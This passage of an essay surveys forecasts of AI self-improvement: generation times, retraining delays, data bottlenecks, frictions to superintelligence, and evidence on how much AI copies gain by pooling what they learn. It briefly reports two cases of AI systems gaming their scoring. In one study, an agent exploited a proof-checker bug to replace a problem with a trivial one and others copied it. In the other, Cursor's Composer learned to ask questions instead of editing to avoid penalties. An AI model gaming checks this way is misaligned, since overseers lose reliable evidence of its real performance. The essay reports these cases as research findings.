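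On this account, AI could substitute for labour as coal substituted for land. The comparison supports the mechanism in the growth models, since it suggests that replacing a scarce input can speed up a whole economy without an equal improvement in everything else. It is weaker evidence about how fast growth would be, because Britain's transformation took generations and growth in industrial countries has since been around 2% a year per person, far below the rates in the table above. Labour also has many more uses than farmland, so there are more places where AI might fail to replace it.

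The comparison does suggest what to measure. For AI to end the economy's dependence on labour, the AI sector would have to become most of the economy, and its supply chain would have to need very few people. That chain includes chip design, chip factories, data centre construction and electricity generation. When the essay appeared, many researchers were tracking the growth of AI, but its author knew of no serious attempt to measure how much labour the supply chain uses. Labour's share of income across the economy had not yet fallen much in the 2020s. A reader suggested starting with US government data on the tasks in each occupation, which go back to 1998. Measuring the supply chain's labour would test the theory without guessing about future AI, because a supply chain that still spends most of its money on wages cannot expand much faster than its workforce.

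The Industrial Revolution also gives some evidence on whether governments could hold back such a change. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and workers left, until the government repealed the bans. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth from AI, because the gains would be so large. But they take the possibility seriously, since advanced AI needs large data centres, which are easier to find than smuggled blueprints.

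The essay's author considers growth through substitution incompatible with a software-only singularity. AI might improve itself very quickly, but its effect on the economy would still be delayed by the time it takes to build power stations, factories and other capital. Davidson and colleagues' six-year result does not fully answer this objection, because their simulation starts with software research already automated and counts progress in technology as well as in output. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of a forecast, since an AI company could have a vastly more capable model within months of automating its research, while the rest of the economy was still building power stations and factories.

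## The view that delays and real-world experience set the pace

Some researchers expect delays to set the pace of AI progress. Power stations and factories take time to build, a new model has to finish training before it can help with research, and an experiment has to finish before anyone can learn from it. These researchers accept that copying, speed and pooled learning will make progress faster. But they doubt that the gains can build on one another ever more quickly, because an improvement can't contribute to the next one until it is in use.

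### Improvement in rounds

The research equation treats improvement as continuous, so a better algorithm immediately adds to the labour working on the next one. Ord argues that improvement comes in rounds, because an AI system helps build its successor, which can't help build the next system until it is running. He calls the length of a round the *generation time*, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

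Suppose that every round takes six months and adds the square of the current capability:

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 within two and a half years. It is finite on every date, because only finitely many rounds have happened and each added a finite amount. The continuous version of the same rule is d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with time measured in rounds. This version reaches infinity after six months, when the version with rounds has only reached 2.

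For capability to reach infinity by some date, infinitely many rounds must fit in before that date. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. If *T*(*n*) is the length of round *n* and Δ*A*(*n*) is the gain from it, growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

- *T*(1) + *T*(2) + *T*(3) + … adds up to a finite time.
- Δ*A*(1) + Δ*A*(2) + Δ*A*(3) + … grows beyond every limit.

Rounds that halve in length meet the first condition, but rounds of fixed length fail it however large the gains are. Ord takes his example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers taking over the work of making chips faster. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. Because the researchers run on the new chips, they then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, at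 which point chip speed becomes infinite.

Ord doubts that this could happen because, in the same example, the eleventh generation of chips would have to go from design to working product in 17 hours, and the twentieth in two minutes.

Large gains cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If round *n* takes 1/*n* years, the total time grows without limit, so growth is never singular, even if each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. If round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and growth is singular even if round *n* adds only 1/*n*. To judge whether growth could be singular, a forecaster should therefore ask how short the rounds can get, which matters much more than the size of each gain.

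### From seconds to decades

AI development contains many loops of different lengths. In Ord's examples, an agent can rewrite its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips, takes decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold will soon run out of useful changes if the model stays the same. Ord thinks that AI could shorten every loop considerably, but that each has some minimum length.

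With a minimum length, growth depends on what each round adds. A fixed amount per round gives linear growth in the end, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. Ord finds the second case plausible, and it leads him to expect four phases:

- People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
- AI does more and more of the research, which shortens the rounds. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
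- The rounds stop getting shorter. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
- Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The third phase could still be extremely fast. If each round doubled capability, and automation cut a round from a year to a month, capability would grow 4,096-fold each year instead of doubling. The ceiling might also be well below the limits of intelligence, since the available training data or the type of chip could stop progress first.

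Growth measurements alone cannot show whether a singularity is coming. Ord describes a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, rising about 1,300-fold in the first year but never reaching infinity. He suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

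Researchers have studied the time needed to train new models more closely than the other delays. The research organisation Forethought estimated its effect in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), when training a leading model took about three months. A company can shorten training by giving up some capability. If an algorithm halves the computation a model needs, the company can train an equally good model in half the time, provided it can spread the work over enough chips. In Forethought's median case, the pace of software progress doubles after every five doublings of software efficiency. Using one more doubling to shorten training raises the total to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

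The delay is much greater if AI takes over research suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. In Forethought's simple simulation, the level of software then becomes infinite after about 16 months, compared with 5 months if new algorithms needed no retraining. If training runs start at 30 days, the process takes about twice as long as it would without retraining. Neither calculation sets a minimum length for a training run, so both still end in a singularity. They are useful for estimating how much retraining would slow the early stages, but not for answering Ord's objection about the end.

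### Skill that needs real problems

Ord's argument is about how long it takes to build a better system, whereas *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) is about what a system can learn inside a data centre. Reed argues that nobody becomes good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that most problems come only from slow contact with the world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated AI system that improves itself against tests to get better at the tests without becoming much better at the work they represent.

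In his account, AI systems become good at what they get to practise, which is why a model could pass a bar examination and lose at noughts and crosses. Programming was easy to practise because the internet holds an enormous amount of code, and the code is the work itself. For most other jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning would not help if the records a model needs do not exist. (He admits that his claim about what data companies have is partly a guess.)

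The usual answer is to simulate the missing practice. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that an AI system can repeat a simulated task billions of times, and that the program AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours. Chess has exact rules, so the games AlphaZero played against itself were real games. A simulated workplace can only be as accurate as its designer's knowledge of a real one. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used programming test. If graders are this unreliable for code, AI researchers in a data centre would find it even harder to tell whether they had improved a model's ability to win an election.

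Reed also makes a more speculative argument, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some information exists only once people act. Customers show what they want when they choose between real products, so even a perfect simulator could not produce their choices in advance. He therefore expects superintelligence in most fields to require wide use of AI across the economy, as in Patel's broadly deployed intelligence explosion.

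*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) gives the main reply, which relies on the difference between a trained model and the algorithm that trained it. The algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, although a network trained only on chess cannot play Go. The transformer, a network design made for processing text, also works for images, sound and robots, and the human brain evolved among hunters but can learn string theory. AI researchers in a data centre could therefore develop a very efficient learning algorithm on digital tasks, test it on unfamiliar digital tasks and a few real-world ones, and then release it into the economy to learn each job.

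Reed doubts that they could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought has the better argument here, because the examples of transfer are striking and a company that deliberately tests for transfer has an advantage over evolution, which did not. But Forethought accepts much of what Reed says about the finished skills, since the new system still has to learn the jobs in the real world.

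Forethought also expects a shortage of data to slow research inside the data centre. Current models understand current methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about them. No such material will exist for methods that AI has just invented, so a system that matches human researchers on old methods might do worse than they do on new ones. Once AI does better work than human experts, companies will no longer be able to improve its training data by paying experts for examples. Forethought argues that these problems make every later step harder by about the same amount, so progress takes longer but still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

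### A million copies and one clinical trial

Pooled learning seems to solve the problem of slow experience, since a million copies of an AI can work in the economy at once. Forethought similarly calculates that if a thousand workers in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI company would have about 300 years of experience in each job. It guesses that AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

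However, these 300 years consist of a thousand separate four-month periods. They would show how an architect draws plans and answers clients, but no recording that began with a new design would show whether the roof leaked two winters later. Similarly, the million copies that Steinhardt imagines would together gain 2,700 years of experience in a day, but that experience would include nothing that happens after that day.

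Learning in such cases depends on how many times a learner can act, see the result and try something better. Extra copies allow more attempts in each round but do not add rounds, as the rough examples in the table show.

| Time until the result is known | Example | Rounds in five years |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | Running a program's tests | 2.6 million |
| One day | Trying a new advertisement | 1,826 |
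| Three months | Reorganising a sales team | 20 |
| Two and a half years | Following patients in a clinical trial | 2 |

Making more attempts in each round can be very valuable. A million AI copies could try a million advertisements on the first day and all use the best one on the second. They could also run many clinical trials side by side, if enough patients volunteered, and spend less time on design and paperwork. But an effect that takes two years to appear would still take two years, and a trial whose design depends on an earlier result would have to wait for that result.

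War is a harder case, since copies of an AI system cannot fight a thousand wars for practice and a simulated enemy will do only what its designers expected. Reed doubts that any AI company has data that would show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He thinks even a much better model would need advice from the front and evidence of how its first prototypes failed. But a drone usually succeeds or fails within hours, and an army that flies thousands of them could pool the results every night. Drone design could then improve quickly while the strategy of the war, which gives one result after years, hardly improved.

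Pooled learning therefore removes the shortage of experience in jobs where results arrive quickly and many copies of an AI system can work separately, which probably includes much office work. It helps least where results are slow, events are rare or each decision depends on the last. A forecast that gives one date for AI to master all work would miss this difference.

### Seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that might slow progress from human-level AI to superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large organisations of people.

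| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The supply of good training data grows too slowly | Synthetic data, simulation, more efficient learning |
| Money and natural resources | Spending, chips and energy cannot keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, new infrastructure |
| Limits of neural networks | Current methods may be unable to reach human level | New methods, which AI could help to find |
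| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort or larger experiments | AI researchers, better choice of experiments |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts may not form new ones | Large groups of AI systems, learning by direct interaction |
| Evaluation | Nobody has a fast, general test for abilities above human level | AI that writes tests and assists human graders |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to restrictions | Economic and military competition |

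Genewein and colleagues leave open which of these would stop progress and which would only slow it. Extra copies of an AI help with some much more than others. For example, keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. They therefore suggest that the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor friction, but they apply this only to the thinking involved. Experiments may still get larger and slower.

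The abstraction barrier could make experiments more important. A model trained only on pre-Newtonian science would probably not arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If AI systems have to discover such concepts themselves, they must test them against the physical world. Genewein and colleagues call this the *embodied bottleneck*. Chemical reactions take time, and nobody can simulate a new organism exactly, so progress might be limited to the speed of experimental science.

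Recent mathematics provides some evidence against this view. AI systems have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, can break down in finite time. This goes beyond what people had proved. But a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for anything in the physical world, so delays and the need for real-world experience hardly limit progress in mathematics.

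Evaluation is the friction closest to Reed's argument. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. Copies that pool their experience therefore need an outside check, which is slow in many fields.

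### Fast growth without a singularity

None of these delays has to keep growth slow. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, put a fixed delay *D* into the research equation:

dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) (k A(t−D))^λ

Today's AI researchers run on software from *D* months ago, while the difficulty of the next discovery depends on today's software. In any period of length *D*, software from before the period determines how much labour is available, so capability cannot reach infinity within it. The same is true of every later period, so any fixed delay removes the singularity, however high the returns to research are.

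Growth is still faster than exponential if the returns, λ/β, are above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of *A* is multiplied by λ/β in each period *D*. With returns of 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth follows this pattern, software that has become 10 times as efficient as it was at the start becomes 100 times as efficient after 6.4 months, 10,000 times after 13 months and 100 million times after 19. At this pace, efficiency would pass the lowest of Davidson and Houlden's ceilings within 19 months and reach the highest in just over two years, if growth did not slow down before then.

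The length of the delay makes a great difference. If *D* were a year, going from 10 times to 100 million times would take more than six years. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related limit on what extra research labour can do. Suppose each improvement leads to *R* times as much improvement in the next development cycle, after allowing for harder research. If a cycle takes τ years, the effect of an improvement can grow at a yearly rate of at most

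ln(R) / τ

With *R* = 2 and a cycle of six months, the effect cannot double in less than six months, no matter how many copies are working. To go faster, a company would have to shorten the cycle or raise *R*.

The result from Li and colleagues assumes that all feedback passes through the delay. But a company can also improve a model's instructions, tools or efficiency and benefit almost at once. If such improvements could continue indefinitely, they might bring the singularity back. Ord expects them to run out quickly without a better model. This is plausible, but he supports it with examples and no measurements.

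Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AI's work on its own development would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, but he did not conclude that such work would be safe. If AI research became ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

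## Evidence on how much copies gain by sharing what they learn

Pooled learning can drive AI progress only if the thousandth or millionth copy still adds something. Steinhardt's estimate of 2,500 years of learning a day assumes that every copy adds as much as the first, while Patel guesses that the gains follow a power law, with each copy adding less than the one before. Engineers have tested several ways of sharing, often for other reasons, such as making training cheaper. Few tests involved more than ten learners and the largest had 96, so any figure for a million copies is an extrapolation.

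### Averaging every update

In the training Hinton describes, chips average their updates, and each example produces a slightly different update to the weights. The average update over all possible examples is the *gradient*, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's error fastest. A batch of *B* examples gives an estimate of the gradient that gets more accurate as *B* grows. Once the estimate is nearly exact, more examples hardly improve it.

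McCandlish and colleagues worked out the consequences in 2018. Let *G* be the true gradient, Σ the covariance matrix that describes how much the gradients of single examples differ, and *H* the matrix that describes how the error curves. On average, an update of size η reduces the error by

η|G|² − ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The first term is the gain from moving in the right direction. The second is the loss from overshooting, which is worse when the estimate is noisy. With the best choice of η, the progress from one update is

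(largest possible progress) / (1 + B*/B), where B* = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

*B** is the *critical batch size*. A batch of this size yields half the maximum possible progress, a batch ten times as big yields 91%, and one a hundred times as big yields 99%. If each copy supplies the same amount of data, progress grows almost in proportion to the number of copies while the batch is well below *B**. Once the batch reaches *B**, even a hundred times as many copies would less than double the progress.

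Developers often estimate *B** with the simpler formula tr(Σ)/|G|². Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, point out that this formula assumes equal curvature in every direction and a simpler training algorithm than language model developers use. They measured the critical batch size directly on two open models with one billion and seven billion weights. They continued training from saved versions of each model with different batch sizes, using two billion tokens for each run, and looked for the largest batch size that did about as well as the smaller ones.

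The critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The simpler formula's estimate was several orders of magnitude too low. The pattern was similar for both models, so a bigger model doesn't seem to let more copies contribute to each update.

A longer training run does allow larger batches. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to earlier experiments:

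B* = 22.91 × D^0.47

*D* is the total number of training tokens. The formula gives a critical batch size of 0.4 million tokens for a run of one billion tokens, and 4 million for a run of 152 billion. These estimates may be somewhat too low. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.2 million, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that batches of up to 2 million tokens did almost equally well at that length.

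The exponent matters more for very large numbers of copies. If copies collected a million times as much experience, the formula would allow batches about 660 times as large. Using all the experience would then require about 1,500 times as many updates, which a developer must make one after another.

In Steinhardt's example, a million copies that each think at 500 tokens a minute produce 720 billion tokens a day. At 17 million tokens per update, training on all of them within a day would take 43,000 updates, or one every two seconds. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one update takes about 20 seconds for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. At that speed, the model would need ten days to learn from one day's experience, and 100,000 copies would supply as much data as it could use efficiently.

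These figures come from training on ordinary text. Feedback from users is noisier, which raises the critical size. Jackson and colleagues found that Cursor's Composer model needed large batches to learn from this feedback. More copies can therefore contribute usefully, but each one contributes less.

### Learning apart and averaging later

Chips need very fast connections to average every update, and copies working in different places may lack them. *Federated learning*, which McMahan and colleagues described in 2017, doesn't require such connections. Each device trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the change in the copy's weights to a central server like the one Steinhardt imagined.

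DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, applies a similar method to data centres. Several replicas of a model start with the same weights. Each makes a fixed number of updates, usually 30 in the experiments of Charles and colleagues, on its own share of the data. The program then averages the replicas' total changes, applies the average to a central model with some momentum from earlier rounds, and copies the result to all replicas.

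Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 10 billion weights with one to eight replicas. The table shows how much DiLoCo's error in predicting unseen text differed from that of ordinary training, where chips average every update. Negative numbers mean DiLoCo did better.

| Weights in the model | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
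| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Learning apart costs little, and it costs less as models get larger. The total amount of text was the same in every column, however, so eight replicas each saw an eighth of it. The experiment therefore measures the penalty for dividing up a fixed amount of experience, whereas copies at work in the economy would each bring new experience. (The gain with one replica has nothing to do with sharing. It comes from the momentum.)

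Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to the error for a model with *N* weights and *M* replicas:

error = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

Each doubling of the number of replicas raises the error by about 0.8%. If the formula held far beyond eight replicas, a thousand replicas would raise the error by 8%, and making the model 2.3 times as large would offset that. The best batch size also grew with the number of replicas, *M*, roughly as *M*^0.34, so training replicas separately loosens the limit on batch size a little.

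The replicas can also train for long periods without exchanging what they learn. In a simulation of a model with 405 billion weights, ordinary training needed a connection of 126.5 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing half the time. With 300 updates between exchanges, 0.7 gigabits a second was enough. Less frequent exchanges raised the error somewhat, but by less in larger models.

These results make Steinhardt's central server look feasible for a modest number of copies. But all the replicas learned from the same kind of web text. The weights of a copy in a hospital and a copy in a law firm would probably diverge more, which would make their average less useful to either copy.

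### Merging finished specialists

A developer can also train specialised models separately and combine them only once, at the end. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested what each extra specialist adds. They started from models of seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. At each size they trained nine specialists, one for each of five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. They then combined the specialists in different ways to produce 10,866 merged models.

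Averaged over the possible combinations, the error of a model merged from *k* specialists was close to

L + A/(k + b)

*L* is the lowest error merging could reach, *A* sets how much merging can help, and *b* is a small correction. Most of the improvement came from the first five or six specialists. Larger models had a lower *L* and got close to it with fewer specialists.

The curve flattens because merging averages the specialists' changes to the weights. Each change has a part shared with the others and a part of its own. Averaging *k* changes leaves the shared part the same but shrinks each specialist's own part to 1/*k* of its size. As *k* grows, the merged model approaches the original model plus the average change, so it never gains everything the specialists learned. If *b* is close to zero, five specialists achieve 80% of the possible improvement over one, nine achieve 89%, and the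 thousandth would add only about a millionth of the possible improvement.

For very large numbers of copies, this is much worse than Patel's power law, under which the total keeps growing. However, Wang and colleagues tested at most nine specialists, and their explanation assumes that each gets equal weight. They note that learned weightings could change the shape of the curve. Two of the four merging rules they tested, TIES and DARE, trim or mask the changes to reduce conflicts between specialists. The differences between the four rules shrank with larger models and more specialists.

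Merging needs almost no computation, and its results came close to those of one model trained on all nine subjects together. A developer with enough resources can avoid the dilution by collecting the copies' data and training one model on it. DiLoCo also reduces the dilution, because the replicas continue from the combined model after every exchange, so their next changes build on what all of them have learned.

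### Notes and skills instead of weights

AI agents (models that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks) can also share written notes, even if their weights differ. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) sorts what agents can exchange into types such as experience, skills and shared vocabulary, and lists how each type can improve the agent that receives it. For example, if one agent finds that a tool fails on some inputs, others could store a warning in memory or correct the tool's description.

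*OpenKAGE* (2026) describes a program that combines the written notes of a group of agents into a shared collection every few days, rewording them where that helps. The program leaves the code of the agents' skills unchanged, because rewording could break it. Each skill keeps its author's name and a record of its successes and failures.

*Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) has the most direct comparison of shared and separate notes. Ten agents each answered 50 questions, in different orders, and shared their successful attempts and the rules they drew from them. Their success rate reached 62%. A single agent needed 500 questions to do as well, so ten agents working in parallel learned as much from 500 attempts as one agent working in sequence.

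That is the best possible result for sharing, but it covers only ten agents. The success rate is also for the last agent in each round, which could read what the other nine had just done. Because the agents took the questions in different orders, the last agent could probably often find a note on the question it was working on. Copies doing different jobs would seldom find notes on the exact task they faced.

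*EMR* (2026) reports a less favourable result for agents that discuss medical questions and save lessons from their reasoning. Accuracy rose as the number of agents increased from small to moderate, then levelled off. Adding agents also added opinions on each question, so shared experience may explain only part of the rise.

Tests of stored experience can also make remembered answers look like learning. In *Synergy* (2026), an agent's score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified rose from 63.0% to 82.6% as it accumulated experience, with most of the gain in the early stages. But the agent worked through the same set of problems repeatedly. A forecaster would need to know how much the stored experience helps a new agent with new problems.

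*SkillOS* (2026) argues that once a collection of notes covers thousands of tasks, finding the right entry becomes harder than deciding what to store. At that scale, a new agent may add useful notes but make other agents' notes harder to find. The paper also lists open questions about sharing, such as what to do when two agents edit a skill in conflicting ways, or when a skill helps one agent and makes another fail.

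### Products that learn from their users

Cursor has published the most detailed results from products in use. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how its autocompletion model, Tab, learns when to suggest an edit. They use a simplified score of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average score for making a suggestion is

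0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)

This is positive when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent below that.

The version that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they did not want. This made the product less distracting, but it is weak evidence that the model became better at programming.

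The training method requires data from the current version of the model because it adjusts the choices that this version makes. Cursor therefore has to release each new version and watch how people respond before it can take the next training step. This cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025, which allows 12 to 16 steps a day. More users would provide more data for each step but would not make the steps more frequent.

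Composer learns in a similar way. In a test with real users in early 2026, its edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays were 10.3% shorter. Jackson and colleagues do not report how these gains depended on the number of users.

Feedback from more users averages out random noise, but it cannot correct a fault in the score itself. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Without a correction, it would have made far fewer edits. More users would only have taught it this unwanted behavior more reliably.

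GitHub relies more on people to improve Copilot's edit suggestions. Its engineers train dozens of candidate models a month and fix problems that programmers report. They try each candidate on test cases, then in their own work, and then give the most promising ones to a small share of users. Feedback on one version can improve the next version for everyone, but engineers decide which feedback to use.

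### Robot fleets

Robots provide clearer evidence because researchers can count the robots and their attempts. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports how many attempts each robot needed before a shared model could move a bowl successfully 80% of the time.

| Robots | Attempts per robot | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 150 | About 150 |
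| 2 | 325 | 650 |
| 4 | 147 | 588 |
| 8 | 64 | 512 |

Eight robots learned five times as fast as two, although there were only four times as many of them. But they learned only about 2.3 times as fast as a single robot, and needed more than three times as many attempts in total. The single robot had an easier task because it always saw the same background. The others had to learn to cope with several backgrounds, which took longer but should produce a model that works in more places. A curve that starts from one copy in one setting can therefore understate the benefit of pooling.

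*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes the largest test, with up to 96 robots. People first taught the robots with demonstrations and corrections. After that, the robots learned from one another's attempts, while people only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the equipment. When a robot failed, a program took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of the attempt and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the shared model more heavily on what the successful robots had done at those moments.

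The researchers gave every robot the same working time, so a larger fleet collected more experience. Success generally rose with fleet size on the five tasks. On one task, packaging a phone in several stages, training with 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers tested each model 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data, so the improvement came from experience that other robots had collected.

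These percentages correspond to 25 failures in 120 attempts before the fleet's training and two afterwards. A fleet of a thousand robots could have removed at most those two failures, so the test cannot measure what the thousandth robot would add. Measuring that would take a harder task or many more trials. The robots on each task also learned only that task, which is much narrower than one model learning every job in the economy.

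Keeping the fleet running was less of a problem. The fleet had a robot or connection failure every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots carried on, and faults took up only 1.3% of the fleet's total time.

### One customer's model or everyone's

Many products that companies describe as learning on the job update a model for a single customer. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026), Amazon's Nova Forge service lets companies build private variants of Amazon's models. The start-up Noeri, which raised $110 million in November 2026, offers companies specialised AI systems that keep learning from their own work. Noeri promises in *The plural of intelligence* that these systems "remain entirely yours". Cursor is also considering versions of Composer for particular organisations.

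Such products could make continual learning common without copies sharing what they learn, so a forecaster who sees AI systems learning on the job should also ask which copies receive the lessons.

Privacy is one reason to keep customers' models separate. Federated learning keeps the original data with the customer, but the weight updates can still reveal some of it. A developer can also delete one customer's private model, or a note that carries its author's name, but can't easily remove one customer's influence from weights that thousands of customers have helped to train. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists privacy, deliberate poisoning and undoing updates among the problems companies must solve before letting deployed models change their own weights. It predicts that such learning will appear first in high-volume, valuable work with clear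 feedback, a description that fits Cursor's products well.

Sharing one model among customers is cheaper than running separate weights for each. A compromise is *low-rank adaptation*, which trains a small set of additional weights for each customer while all of them share the unchanged main model. Transformer compares the memory each set needs to that of a short phone video. The method suits small adjustments but can't handle large changes in skill. Dwarkesh Podcast notes that small customers face high costs only if learning a company's work requires changing all the weights.

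Forgetting is a problem for both kinds of model. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied it at the engineering company Bosch, where models had to predict maintenance needs for 25 product configurations introduced over five years. The machines produced too much data to store it all and retrain from scratch.

Methods designed to prevent forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary training on the new data and training a separate model for each configuration. In this case, carrying over what was learned between products worked better than learning about each product separately. However, the models were used for a much narrower task than language models are, and all the data belonged to one company.

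### What the leading laboratories have released

In January 2026, the leading laboratories still updated their models only in separate rounds of training, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. Users' experience can therefore reach every copy, but only in occasional batches and after people decide what to include. Memory features, such as Claude's, store information in a separate database and leave the model's weights unchanged.

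Google's Nested Learning, a later method for building models that update themselves, divides a model into parts that change quickly, to take in new information, and parts that change slowly, to protect what it has already learned. HOPE, the model Google built with it, did better than standard designs on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably only made models forget a little less. The tests did not examine whether HOPE could learn new skills in real work or involve many copies pooling their experience.

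The Chinese company DeepSeek also seems to take the problem seriously. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a record of a May 2026 investor meeting at which the founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently called continual learning central to the company's research. DeepSeek has not confirmed the record.

By early December 2026, no leading laboratory appeared to have released a general-purpose model that continuously updates its weights from all its users' work. Sholto Douglas had predicted that someone would solve continual learning satisfactorily by the end of 2026, which was then only a few weeks away.

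### Measuring what each extra copy adds

A published curve showing how performance changes with the number of copies contributing experience would settle much of the disagreement. *Learning from Fleet Experience* has the right basic design because it fixed each robot's working time, varied the number of robots and tested the result on other robots. For language models, the curve would have to run from one copy to many thousands, with each copy doing different work for the same length of time. The final test should use new tasks, so that copies can't succeed by looking up old answers.

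The experiment would also need a single copy that received the same total experience in sequence. If the single copy did much better than the parallel copies, the problem would be learning in parallel, which a company could fix with better ways of combining what copies learn. If both levelled off at the same point, there would be little left to learn from the extra experience, and that would limit any method that uses the same experience.

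Cursor could run a small version of this experiment now by training three versions of Composer, one on feedback from all its users, one on feedback from a tenth of them and one on feedback from a hundredth, and comparing them on the same kinds of work. Feedback from all users had improved how often edits remained in the code by 2.28%. The table shows the improvement expected from smaller groups under different assumptions.

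| How the gain depends on the number of users | Gain from a tenth of users | Gain from a hundredth of users |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| Power law with exponent 0.5 | 0.72% | 0.23% |
| Power law with exponent 0.25 | 1.28% | 0.72% |
| Already levelled off | Nearly 2.28% | Nearly 2.28% |

If about half of all edits remain in the code, Cursor would need roughly half a million edits from each version to tell the two power laws apart with a tenth of its users. At the rate it collects feedback, it could probably gather that many within days.

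## Evidence on whether AI labour can replace people and make up for scarce chips

A company can improve its AI systems by pooling what they learn, or it can put more of them to work. How much the extra systems achieve depends on what else the work requires. AI research requires chips for experiments, and a company could soon have far more AI systems doing research than experiments for them to run. In the wider economy, AI systems have to take over enough human work to pay for the next generation of chips. Disagreements about whether they can do so, and about how much scarce chips limit AI research, depend largely on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another.

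### A hundred times the labour on the same chips

Economists usually work with a formula in which this elasticity is constant. If *K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is research labour, the combined research effort is

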